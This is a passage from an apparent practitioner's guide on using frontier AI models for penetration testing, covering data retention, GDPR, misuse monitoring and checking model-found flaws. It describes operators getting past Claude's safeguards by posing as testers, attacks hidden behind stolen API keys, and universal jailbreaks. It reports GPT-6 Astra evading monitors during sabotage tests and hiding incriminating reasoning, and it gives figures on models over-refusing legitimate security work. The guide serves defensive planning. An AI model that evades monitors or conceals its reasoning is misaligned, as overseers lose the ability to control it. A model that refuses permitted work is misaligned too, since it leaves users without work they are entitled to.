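The rule applies to the model on every cloud platform. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned in June that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had already negotiated. It also noted that any supplier could switch to a model with such a rule overnight. A client's data terms can therefore change when its consultancy switches models, for instance to a backup when its first choice is unavailable. The contract should name the permitted models and give the retention period for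 each.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with a ZDR arrangement. Conversations from a penetration test are more likely to be flagged than those from most other work, because consultants may ask for working exploits, which such systems are designed to detect. Anthropic may well treat approved accounts differently, but the insurer should plan for some of its records to be kept longer than 30 days.

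Anthropic also offers eligible customers a temporary ZDR option as a bridge to a newer arrangement. A consultancy's work for a client doesn't appear to qualify. The option covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 but none of the Mythos models. It is also for customers' "own internal business applications", and a test of the insurer's network is not an internal application of the consultancy. Anthropic lets the makers of certain products built on Claude extend the option to their own business customers under agreed terms, but that exception applies only to products and only to Fable.

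Anthropic's documentation says a consultancy could still use Mythos with ZDR if Anthropic expressly authorises it, so a client promised this should ask to see the authorisation. An old ZDR agreement is not enough, because it only lets the consultancy use Mythos by turning on 30-day retention for a particular workspace. The consultancy can do this for the insurer's workspace alone and keep ZDR for its other clients, which is another reason to give each client a separate workspace.

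Some features have their own data retention rules. The tools a testing agent uses most, such as the command line and the text editor, run on the consultancy's side and qualify for ZDR. But a file that a consultant uploads through Anthropic's Files API stays there until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the consultancy has set. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its system to block features that don't qualify. Transcripts of Claude Code sessions that are available through Anthropic's Compliance API are kept for six years by default, far longer than the 30 days an insurer may have negotiated, unless the organisation has set a shorter period.

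OpenAI's rules are more flexible but less predictable. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can choose ZDR for a whole organisation or a single project, but OpenAI can declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after giving that customer written notice. It may then store the content in encrypted form without human review. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep the content its classifiers flag and let its staff read it. The notice would go to the consultancy, so the contract should require it to forward the notice to the insurer before the new terms take effect.

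### Keeping the content with the customer

In August, OpenAI promised to preserve zero data retention (ZDR), while Anthropic insisted on retention. Anthropic has since adopted a design much like OpenAI's, in which the customer stores the content and the developer's software searches it for misuse.

Anthropic calls its version Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon, Microsoft or Google cloud account and controls the encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's system sends this storage the records needed for monitoring, which the company calls Sealed Safety Data. Software analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities or signs of stolen credentials. If it finds something, it alerts the customer, whose own staff investigate.

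Under EFS, no Anthropic employee needs to read the content. Help Net Security noted that the customer therefore has to staff the alert queue, and that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window. Anthropic has a reason to keep the length secret, because an attacker who knew it could space out requests to avoid detection. But without knowing it, a client can't judge how much the monitoring would miss.

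Customers choose each part of EFS separately. For example, they can use their own storage without their own keys, or use either one without fully automated review. A consultancy could truthfully tell a client that it uses EFS while Anthropic still stores the logs, so the client should ask which parts the consultancy has turned on.

EFS appears to be the most promising route to ZDR for a Mythos engagement, because eligible organisations can use the Mythos models under it but not under the temporary option. The two-year exception for flagged content may still apply, although Anthropic's announcement of EFS suggests otherwise by describing alerts that go straight to the customer. The consultancy should get Anthropic to confirm in writing which rule applies to flagged records under EFS.

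OpenAI previewed its own version, Private Safety Processing, in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The consulting firm Convective has summarised the implementation guide in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Together they describe the following process for a ZDR customer:

1. The customer sets up storage with Amazon or Microsoft and makes sure that nothing deletes the records early.
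2. When the model answers a request, a safety classifier may refer the exchange for further analysis, or a sampling policy may select it.
3. OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and the reply and writes them to the customer's storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
4. Automated software looks for patterns across related exchanges.
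5. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert and decides whether to act. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

Customers can turn on their own keys, which prevents OpenAI from opening a record with its key alone. OpenAI was also developing a variant in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls.

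Both designs expose the content to the developer's machines, because the model has to process a prompt to answer it and the monitoring software has to process the stored exchanges to compare them. But the designs prevent the developer's employees from reading the content, and they leave no lasting copy in the developer's storage that a thief or a court could obtain. Customers who use their own encryption key also have some control after the fact. They can audit the key's use and remove Anthropic's access, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*.

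Outsiders find these promises hard to check. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that OpenAI's architecture was entirely feasible and that the difficulty was verifying it. One possible answer is remote attestation, in which a server provides cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argued that such methods give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also listed unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a problem because a customer who has checked one version of the monitoring software has learned little about the next.

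Both systems are now available to some customers. According to Convective, OpenAI began its phased rollout on 22 September. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month, and its documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta in November. Although a beta is an odd place for a company's most sensitive data, for many clients it is better than the alternative on Mythos, where Anthropic or a cloud provider keeps the records for 30 days.

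### When the consultancy is the customer

Both developers promise the "customer" control of the content. In the illustration, the consultancy has an account and the insurer does not, so the storage, keys and alerts would belong to the consultancy by default, and the insurer's data would move from the developer's servers to the consultancy's. This is an inference, because neither developer's announcement explains what happens when a customer uses the model on behalf of someone else.

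One testimonial Anthropic published supports the inference. An unnamed firm welcomed being able to hold data "within our environment" while mentioning its clients' regulated and sensitive work. The firm evidently expects to keep the records itself. Anthropic adds that it is working to support third-party offerings for customers eligible for EFS, which could one day give clients a formal role in the arrangement.

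The insurer may be content with this, since the consultancy sees most of the data anyway. But if the software flags one of the 12 consultants for suspected data theft, the alert goes to the consultancy, which has commercial reasons to deal with it quietly. The insurer's contract should require the consultancy to forward every alert about the insurer's test within a fixed time, such as four hours.

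The two companies can also agree on a different place for the records:

| Who holds the records | What the insurer gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The consultancy, in its ordinary storage | The simplest arrangement to set up | The insurer depends on the consultancy for copies, alerts and deletion |
| The consultancy, in separate storage with a key the insurer controls | The insurer can cut off access without asking | If the insurer withdraws the key too soon, the monitoring fails and the developer may suspend the account |
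| The insurer, in its own cloud account | The insurer has the evidence and decides when to delete it | The developer may not allow it |
| An independent company | The consultancy cannot alter the records | The insurer has another company to vet and pay |

The third arrangement, in which the insurer keeps prompts and replies in its own storage under a key it controls, looks best for the insurer. But it would seem to break Anthropic's rule that a managed service may not show customers the model's raw output. Anthropic could make an exception for audit records, and a consultancy with several regulated clients is in a good position to ask for one. Until Anthropic agrees, separate storage with a client-controlled key is the most realistic choice, provided Anthropic or OpenAI accepts the key arrangement.

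These records may be incomplete, whoever holds them. Private Safety Processing saves only the exchanges that a classifier or sampling policy selects, and Gogia noted that it isn't a forensic record for the customer. To find out what an agent did on the night of day 17, the insurer needs the consultancy's own log of every command. Gogia also said that zero retention moves the forensic burden without removing it, which is especially true for a client that has neither the account nor the logs.

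### From day 1 to day 72

Suppose the consultancy in the illustration uses Mythos with ordinary 30-day retention. Anthropic or the cloud provider deletes each day's records from the test about 30 days later.

| At the end of | Ordinary records still held |
|---|---|
| Day 30 | Days 1 to 30 |
| Day 31 | Days 2 to 31 |
| Day 42, the last day of the test | Days 13 to 42 |
| Day 57 | Days 28 to 42 |
| Day 72 | None |

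The test lasts longer than the 30-day retention period, so the developer deletes the early records while the consultants are still at work. If the insurer discovers on day 45 that an agent damaged a database on day 10, the developer will have deleted its copy of that day's prompts about five days earlier. Yet when the final report arrives, the most recent 30 days of client data are still outside the insurer's control. Flagged records can be kept longer, and Anthropic could keep an exchange it flagged on day 20 until about day 750.

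Consultancies often promise to delete a client's data soon after an engagement. A 14-day promise would fall due on day 56, when the developer or cloud provider would still hold 16 days of records, so the consultancy would breach its contract through normal operations. A clause that sets one date for the consultancy's own copies and another, around day 75, for the developer's would be less simple, but the consultancy could meet it.

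### What EU law adds

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data for the controller. If the insurer is subject to the GDPR, it is the controller of its policyholders' records. The consultancy would normally be its processor, and the developer or the cloud provider would be a further processor under the consultancy.

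A processor must have a written contract and follow the controller's documented instructions. Before it brings in another processor, it must get written authorisation, and it must hold that processor to the same data protection obligations. The insurer therefore has a legal reason to insist on knowing whether Anthropic, Amazon or Google holds its records, and a consultancy that changes cloud providers during the test must at least give the insurer a chance to object.

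When its services end, a processor must delete or return the personal data, as the controller chooses, unless EU or member state law requires it to keep them. The GDPR does not set a number of days, so automatic deletion on day 72 is probably defensible if the contract provides for it. Keeping the data for two years is harder to justify, because a developer's policy on flagged content is not a law and a legal duty that exists only in the United States does not fit the exception.

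Policyholders can also ask the insurer to erase their data. Suppose an agent opens a scanned claim on day 20 and the policyholder asks for erasure on day 25. The insurer normally has to respond within a month, by about day 55. With thirty-day retention, the ordinary record expires on about day 50, before that deadline. However, the law also requires erasure without undue delay, and waiting for the record to expire is not the same as acting promptly. The insurer may have a legal duty to keep the claim itself, but that would hardly justify a second copy on a developer's server.

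A more fundamental objection is that the developer keeps the logs partly to protect its own model from abuse by anyone, which the insurer didn't ask it to do. Under the GDPR, a processor that decides on its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Medical records also require one of a short list of special justifications, which doesn't include a company's general interest in security. Developers can answer that monitoring is part of providing a secure service and that customers agree to it by contract. That answer is reasonable for a consultant's instructions, but less convincing when the logs contain the diagnosis of someone who isn't party to the contract. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* calls retention by the provider "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR, which seems fair given that the point is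 unsettled.

If the customer stores the records, the developer no longer has them, which weakens the objection. The objection still partly applies, because the developer's software determines which exchanges to examine and what counts as suspicious. Masking policyholders' data helps wherever the records are stored, because prompts without that data raise none of these difficulties.

European clients also need to consider where their data is processed. OpenAI offers storage and processing in Europe to customers with certain retention controls, at a 10 per cent surcharge for newer models. Its list of models for this option includes GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-5.6 Cyber or GPT-6 Cyber. A consultancy that tells a European client its data will stay in Europe may be thinking of a different model from the one it plans to use. There is a similar gap for American health data, because Anthropic's special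 arrangement for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, excludes Claude Code.

The companies in the illustration split the consultancy's log in two, because deleting everything as soon as possible would satisfy the GDPR but leave the insurer without evidence if a dispute arose in the spring. One part lists each command with its time, target and the consultant responsible, and masks passwords and personal details. The consultancy keeps this part for 12 months. Once Anthropic has confirmed that the rule on raw output allows it, the consultancy also gives the insurer a copy every evening. The other part contains the full prompts and replies, and the consultancy deletes it on day 72 unless either company has reported an incident by then.

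## Detecting misuse when authorised testing resembles an attack

Misuse monitoring is the analysis of model use for signs of attack, stolen credentials or work outside the permitted purpose. During a penetration test, it has to find those signs among thousands of actions that would be crimes without the client's consent. The consultancy's log can show every command an agent ran, but an authorised tester and an attacker may run the same commands.

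### What separates a test from a crime

Developers screen requests with classifiers, AI systems that sort text into categories. For Fable 5, Anthropic uses four categories, ranging from prohibited to benign. Penetration testing, exploit writing and moving from machine to machine count as "high-risk dual use". According to Anthropic, whether such work is legitimate or harmful depends on who does it and under what authority, and a prompt cannot prove either. Even the prohibited category includes techniques that Anthropic admits defenders use regularly, such as evading security software.

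OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how much a response can depend on the user's account. When a user requested an exploit for a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and the version for vetted defenders complied. When the next request was to run the exploit on a live server, the vetted version declined and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. The user did not say who owned the server. OpenAI had already decided what to allow when it chose which users to trust with each model.

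Five kinds of evidence outside the text can help to separate a test from an attack:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The target's owner | Whether the client could have consented to the test | A cloud address may pass to another customer during the test |
| The signed scope | Whether the consent covers this machine and this method | An insider can do harm on a permitted machine |
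| The account | Whose access is in use | A thief with the key looks like the consultant |
| The time | Whether anybody had planned to work then | Agents may have permission to run all night |
| The sequence of actions | Whether the work stopped once it had proved the flaw | A careful thief can copy a little at a time |

The sequence of actions matters most when nothing else looks wrong. In the illustration, the agent only has to open the insurer's dummy claim. If it then copies 6,000 real claims, it has gone well beyond what the test needed, even though the account, machine and date are all correct.

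### Spies who posed as testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

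The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and each task looked legitimate on its own. They also relied mostly on open-source testing tools, so their toolkit looked much like a consultancy's.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. The insurer's rules also require human approval for exploits and found passwords, so a monitor can't treat such approval as a sign of honest work.

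The sustained activity was eventually detected. At the peak of the activity, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Its behaviour after a break-in also differed from a normal tester's. In one database, Claude extracted scrambled passwords, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. A tester might have permission to extract the passwords but has no reason to rank the client's data that way.

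Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Ten days is almost a quarter of the insurer's 42-day test, so a client cannot leave detection to the developer.

Security practitioners complained that outsiders could verify very little of this. A consultant quoted by The Stack summed up Anthropic's report as "90% Flex 10% Value". CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, called the techniques off-the-shelf and criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, that help others recognise the same attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explained that, without them, defenders could not tell whether they too had been victims.

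Experts also disputed the degree of automation. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen told Live Science that the incident looked more like "a hybrid model". Another expert also doubted the autonomy but found some details plausible, including the division into small tasks and the need to correct Claude's invented findings. MITRE has since added the campaign to its widely used catalogue of attack techniques, but the entry follows Anthropic's account so closely that it adds little independent support.

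These criticisms weaken the claim about autonomy more than the lesson for monitoring. Whether Claude did 90 per cent of the work or half of it, the operators got past its training by pretending to run a security test.

### Stolen keys as cover

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It includes attackers' addresses and domains, which partly answers the earlier complaint. In several of the new cases, the attackers avoided suspicion by using somebody else's account:

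- Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
- A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software rotated among them, so the requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners. The campaign got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.
- A Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from an AI vendor's evaluation system, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal kept a scope file for each target, retested findings and merged them into a running report, much as a testing firm would.

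Anthropic points out that a stolen key hides the thief, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. A consultancy's key would hide misuse especially well, because the developer expects that account's requests to look like attacks. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, so these cases show a method that thieves could use against a consultancy, not one they have already used on restricted models.

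The attackers also worked quickly. One went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If the insurer reviewed its alerts every morning, such an attack could begin and end overnight.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, looking for features that distinguish the most dangerous users, and gave each account a risk score out of 100. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

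Moving from machine to machine inside a network was the strongest marker. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. But the insurer is also paying its testers to do this. Because the study included only banned accounts, it cannot show how many honest testers would fit the same pattern.

### What each layer of monitoring sees

No single party has all the evidence, so an engagement needs several layers of monitoring:

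| Layer | Who runs it | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on single requests | The developer | One prompt and its reply, in time to block them | A harmful plan split into ordinary tasks; who owns the target |
| Analysis across sessions and accounts | The developer's software | Repeated attempts, odd hours, one key in use from several places | Work done without the model; patterns too slow for the period it covers |
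| Records of agent actions | The consultancy | Each instruction, command, target and approval | Use of a stolen key with other software; anything an insider deletes |
| Network logs | The client | Connections and data volumes, including those of programs the agent left running | The reason for a command; attacks on anyone else |

Checks on single requests often have two stages, because checking every message carefully would be slow and expensive. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 describes a fast classifier that picks out messages about cybersecurity or biology. A slower model then examines those messages and blocks high-risk replies. This monitoring continues for approved users, although they may do more before it blocks them.

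OpenAI also assesses accounts over time. An account that reaches a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. One warning sign is repeated attempts to combine several flaws into one attack, known as exploit chaining, which good penetration testers also do routinely. OpenAI may respond by tightening the account's restrictions or suspending it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires customers with zero data retention to set up Private Safety Processing, so even they can't opt out of analysis across related requests.

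OpenAI lets companies that serve many users attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so it can act against one user without cutting off the rest. A consultancy could give each consultant a random code as an identifier. If OpenAI then found misuse under one of the 12 codes in the illustration, the other 11 consultants might keep their access.

Some monitoring targets the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes software that reads Astra's written reasoning and actions in real time and intervenes if it detects severe misbehaviour. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. A client should therefore trust records of what an agent did more than the agent's explanation of it.

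The most useful check for a client is to compare the consultancy's records with its own. Each connection from the test machine should correspond to a command in the consultancy's log. An unexplained connection may come from a program that the agent left running, or from a consultant working outside the agent software. However, a consultant who uses the model to attack a stranger's network from home will appear in neither set of records, and only the model's developer might notice.

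### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when misuse is rare. In a hypothetical example, a developer's customers run 200,000 sessions in a month, of which 20 are malicious. A monitor that detects 95 per cent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones would produce 19 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones.

| Type of session | Number of sessions | Alerts |
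|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 19 |
| Innocent | 199,980 | About 2,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | About 2,019 |

Only 19 of the 2,019 alerts, about 0.9 per cent, are real. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewers would need about 500 hours to read them. Detecting every malicious session would add only one real alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would be far more useful, because it would leave about 200 false alerts and raise the share of real ones to almost 9 per cent.

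Authorised tests make the problem worse. Suppose that 2,000 of the innocent sessions are penetration tests, and that the monitor flags 60 per cent of them because they resemble attacks. The tests then produce 1,200 false alerts, and the other innocent sessions produce about 1,980. The tests are one per cent of all sessions but cause more than a third of the alerts, and the share of alerts that are real falls to 0.6 per cent.

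It is safer for the developer to match each alert against a register of authorised tests than to turn off alerts for approved testers, which could let someone with a stolen tester's key work unnoticed. The register lists the accounts, target addresses, methods and dates for each test. If 1,140 of 1,200 test alerts match on every point, reviewers have 60 left to review. An alert stays in the queue if the account matches but the target does not. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of the matched alerts, because an insider who steals data from a permitted machine may trigger alerts that match on every point.

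OpenAI lists "approved-use scoping" among the controls for its more permissive models, but its announcement does not describe a register of individual tests. Some clients would also object to giving a developer a list of their machines. The consultancy and the client can instead match activity to authorised tests themselves.

The number of alerts is manageable for one engagement. If each of the 12 consultants in the illustration runs one session a day, the six-week test consists of 504 sessions. At the same 60 per cent, about 302 of them trigger an alert. If 290 of these match the scope, the insurer has 12 left to investigate.

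### Published error rates

The developers have published few error rates. OpenAI reported that its complete monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6 per cent of the high-risk cybersecurity cases in a test set. It caught 74.9 per cent of risky prompts and 79.8 per cent of risky replies. With an 80.6 per cent detection rate, the monitor in the invented example would catch 16 of the 20 malicious sessions.

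OpenAI chose difficult cases for this test, so the system probably does better on ordinary traffic. But a skilled attacker will try to look like a borderline case. OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate with these figures, so nobody can work out what share of the system's alerts are real.

AISI also found universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past the safeguards on many different requests, in every round of testing, and often developed them within hours. It had help that an attacker would lack, because it could read the monitor's reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

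OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is less relevant to a consultancy using a model with reduced refusals.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on who is using the model. According to Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in under 5 per cent of sessions, but Box pointed out that security teams are not typical users. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI, an evaluation company. In another benchmark it refused about 35 per cent of tasks, and its safeguards flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

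These figures count blocked requests, some of which may not alert a human reviewer. Anthropic later reported fewer false positives with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at launch, though it said Fable 5.1's safeguards still triggered more readily than those of Opus 5. A client should ask the consultancy for its own figures from recent tests, because a rate for all users is a poor guide to the rate for penetration testers.

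False alarms can also make a test less reliable. OpenAI warns that it may block or slow requests even from approved users, or reroute them, sometimes to a fallback model. A weaker fallback may miss a flaw that the original model would have found. The consultancy should record every rerouted request and repeat the important ones.

### Who should receive an alert

Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer monitoring systems send the full alert to the consultancy as the account holder, so the first person to see it may be the person it is about. A dishonest team leader who is copying claims could use an hour's warning to delete files and prepare an excuse.

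The developer's own safeguards can create the same problem. When OpenAI's monitor pauses Astra over a possibly unauthorised action, ChatGPT or Codex may prompt the user to review it before continuing. Over the API, the task stops. The consultancy should require a second person to approve any restart, since the original user may be misusing the model.

| Recipient | Advantage | Danger | Privacy cost |
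|---|---|---|---|
| The consultancy | It has the agent's records and can explain the alert fastest | The suspect or a friend may see it first | Low, because the firm already holds the data |
| The client | It knows its own machines and can disconnect the agent | It may not understand the alert, and sees only its own test | It learns about individual consultants' conduct, and about other clients if they share a project |
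| The developer | It can compare accounts and suspend one | It doesn't know the scope and may stop an honest test | Its staff may read the client's unrepaired flaws and its customers' records |
| An independent reviewer | It has less reason to hide a problem | It costs more and may be slower | Another company sees the material |

Private Safety Processing reduces the loss of privacy from involving the developer, but OpenAI can't tell from an alert's category and severity alone whether the work was authorised. It has to rely on what the customer shares, and a dishonest customer can leave things out.

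For most clients, the best arrangement is to send a short notice simultaneously to a security officer at the client and a compliance officer at the consultancy who does not work on the test. The notice needs only the time, the consultant's code, the target, the category and the severity. It contains none of the model's output, so it should not conflict with Anthropic's rule against showing raw output to customers. If the developer can't send the notice to both officers, the consultancy can set up automatic forwarding that the test team cannot change.

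The two companies should also agree on when someone may read the underlying prompts. According to Help Net Security, large US banks have asked Anthropic "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". In the illustration, a reviewer may open the prompts only if the short notice and the command log do not explain the alert, and the system records who opened them. If the two companies disagree about what the prompts show, an independent reviewer decides. Few alerts should reach that stage, which limits the cost and the number of people who see policyholders' data.

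### What to do when an alert arrives

The insurer and the consultancy agree on five steps before the test:

1. Pause the agent and any programs it started. Disconnect the test machine from the network but leave it switched on, because turning it off erases evidence in its memory.
2. Preserve the records. Suspend automatic deletion, copy the command log and network logs to storage that the test team cannot alter, and note the developer's request numbers.
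3. Check the scope. Compare the account, target, method, time and sequence of actions with the written permission, using the insurer's copy of the scope in case somebody has edited the consultancy's.
4. Notify the people who need to know. The insurer's lawyer decides whether any legal deadline has started, and the owner of any affected supplier machine gets a call. The suspect does not get a copy of the evidence.
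5. Resume or revoke. Two people from different companies must agree to a restart. If they can't explain the alert, the consultancy revokes the account and its keys, and the insurer changes any passwords that the account could have exposed.

If the alert turns out to be false, the consultancy should report it to the developer so that the same work doesn't trigger it again. OpenAI's support staff need the request number, time and exact error message. OpenAI warns customers not to include passwords, exploit targets or a third party's confidential data unless it specifically asks for them.

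At 02:14 on day 23 of the illustration, the developer's software flags one consultant's agent for bulk data collection. The two officers receive the notice and stop the agent by 02:18. The account and the target are in scope, and the consultant had approved the exploit the previous afternoon. But the command log contains a script that copied a whole folder of claims from the old file-transfer server. According to the insurer's network logs, 3 gigabytes went to the test machine and only normal traffic went to the model's host.

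The officers trace the cause to the consultant's instructions, which asked for "evidence of access to the claims" without saying that the dummy claim was enough. They conclude that the agent went too far and that nobody stole the data. The consultancy corrects the instructions, lists the copied files for the insurer and deletes them, and the agent resumes at noon. If the log had contained no such script, the officers would have suspected a stolen key or a consultant working outside the agent software, and revoked the account.

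### Signs that the monitoring is failing

A monitoring system can fail for weeks without anybody noticing. The insurer looks for these signs:

- No alerts arrive during several days of exploit writing. A broken connection is a more likely explanation than unusually polite exploits.
- Reviewers close almost every alert as "authorised testing" within a minute and don't record which part of the scope permits it.
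- The developer's bill shows more use than the consultancy's log. A thief's requests appear on the bill even if they never pass through the agent software.
- The network logs contain connections that no command explains, or the command log has gaps.
- The test team knows about an alert before the two officers do.
- An outsider discovers the problem first, as may have happened with Mythos Preview.

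The insurer also tests the system once a week. The compliance officer arranges a harmless action that should trigger an alert, such as using a spare account to request a scan of an excluded address that the firewall blocks. In the second week, the alert takes 11 hours to arrive because the consultancy's mail filter marked it as spam. The insurer allows scanning but no exploits until the consultancy fixes the filter and a repeat test succeeds.

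## Checking, disclosing and fixing what the model finds

In the first three weeks of the test, the agents in the illustration report 300 findings. The consultants conclude that 90 are false, 50 repeat other findings and 100 are real but minor. The other 60 are valid and serious.

At two hours per finding, checking all 300 takes 600 hours, which is more than a working week for all 12 consultants. A consultancy that skips this work passes it to the client's engineers, who usually know less about attacks and also have to make the repairs. The contract should therefore require a person at the consultancy to reproduce every finding before handing it over.

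### From a report to a tested repair

On day 19, an agent reports that a stranger can run commands on the old file-transfer server through its upload page. The agent rates the flaw critical.

A consultant who did not run that agent repeats the attack on a fresh copy of the server that contains only invented files. Using a fresh copy protects the live system and rules out a weakness that the agent may have created by changing a setting in an earlier attempt. In the repeated attack, the consultant uses a harmless command that writes an empty text file, and then makes an ordinary upload to check that only the attack creates the file.

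The consultant next asks whether an attacker could use the flaw. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, lists questions that only people who know the software can answer well. The questions include whether the fault is merely a bug, whether anyone can reach the affected component, whether somebody has already reported the fault, and whether it lies outside the software's security boundary. A flaw that only an administrator can trigger may give that administrator no new access. The insurer's upload page is open to the internet and needs no login, so anyone can reach this flaw.

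The model's own severity ratings are a poor basis for deciding which flaws to fix first, because a client that followed them would treat many ordinary flaws as urgent. Garrity compared the findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Outside firms agreed with the model more often. Anthropic reported that by May they had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and had confirmed 1,094 of them, or 62 per cent, at that level.

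Severity scores also don't account for combinations of flaws. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) quotes a warning from Rocky Giglio of Cloud Security Pros that attackers can use AI to chain together lesser flaws that a company has put off fixing. Giglio added that a flaw on a machine with a public address may deserve attention before one on a web server that a firewall rule already protects. The insurer therefore ranks each finding by what an intruder could reach after exploiting it. The file-transfer server comes first because it is exposed and full of medical records.

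Each finding then needs an owner, a named engineer who has the authority to change the system and a deadline for doing so. The owner also chooses a temporary measure. For the file-transfer server, the engineer blocks access to the upload page for everyone except the clinics that regularly send claims, which takes an hour and removes most of the danger.

The model can write the repair too, but somebody has to check it. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for vetted defenders patch six serious and complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved, and few patches did. Some fixed only part of the vulnerable code. Others added fragile checks that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six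 difficult flaws are a small sample, and both developers have since released stronger models, but these failures are a good guide to what a retest should cover.

A consultant retests by repeating the original attack and then trying other routes to the same code. Someone from the claims department sends a normal claim to check that the server still works. The engineer then restarts the server and the consultant attacks again, because a restart can undo an unsaved change. The insurer closes the finding only when every machine with the same flaw has passed.

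### What the repair figures count

The best public evidence on fixing the flaws that models find comes from Project Glasswing and Anthropic's scans of open-source software. Critics and supporters often quote figures that count different things.

| Date in 2026 | Count | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May, repeated on 2 June | More than 10,000 | Serious flaws that Glasswing's partners found, mainly in their own software |
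| 2 November | 37,966 | Everything Claude models flagged in open-source code, before any checking |
| 2 November | 6,376 | Those that outside security firms had reviewed; they judged 6,009 to be real |
| 2 November | 5,087 | Those Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an independent check |
| 2 November | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers had released a fix |
| 2 November | 217 | Entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger |

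The harshest assessment was Garrity's review for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It noted that only 217 entries were marked fixed, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings in the same period. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed.

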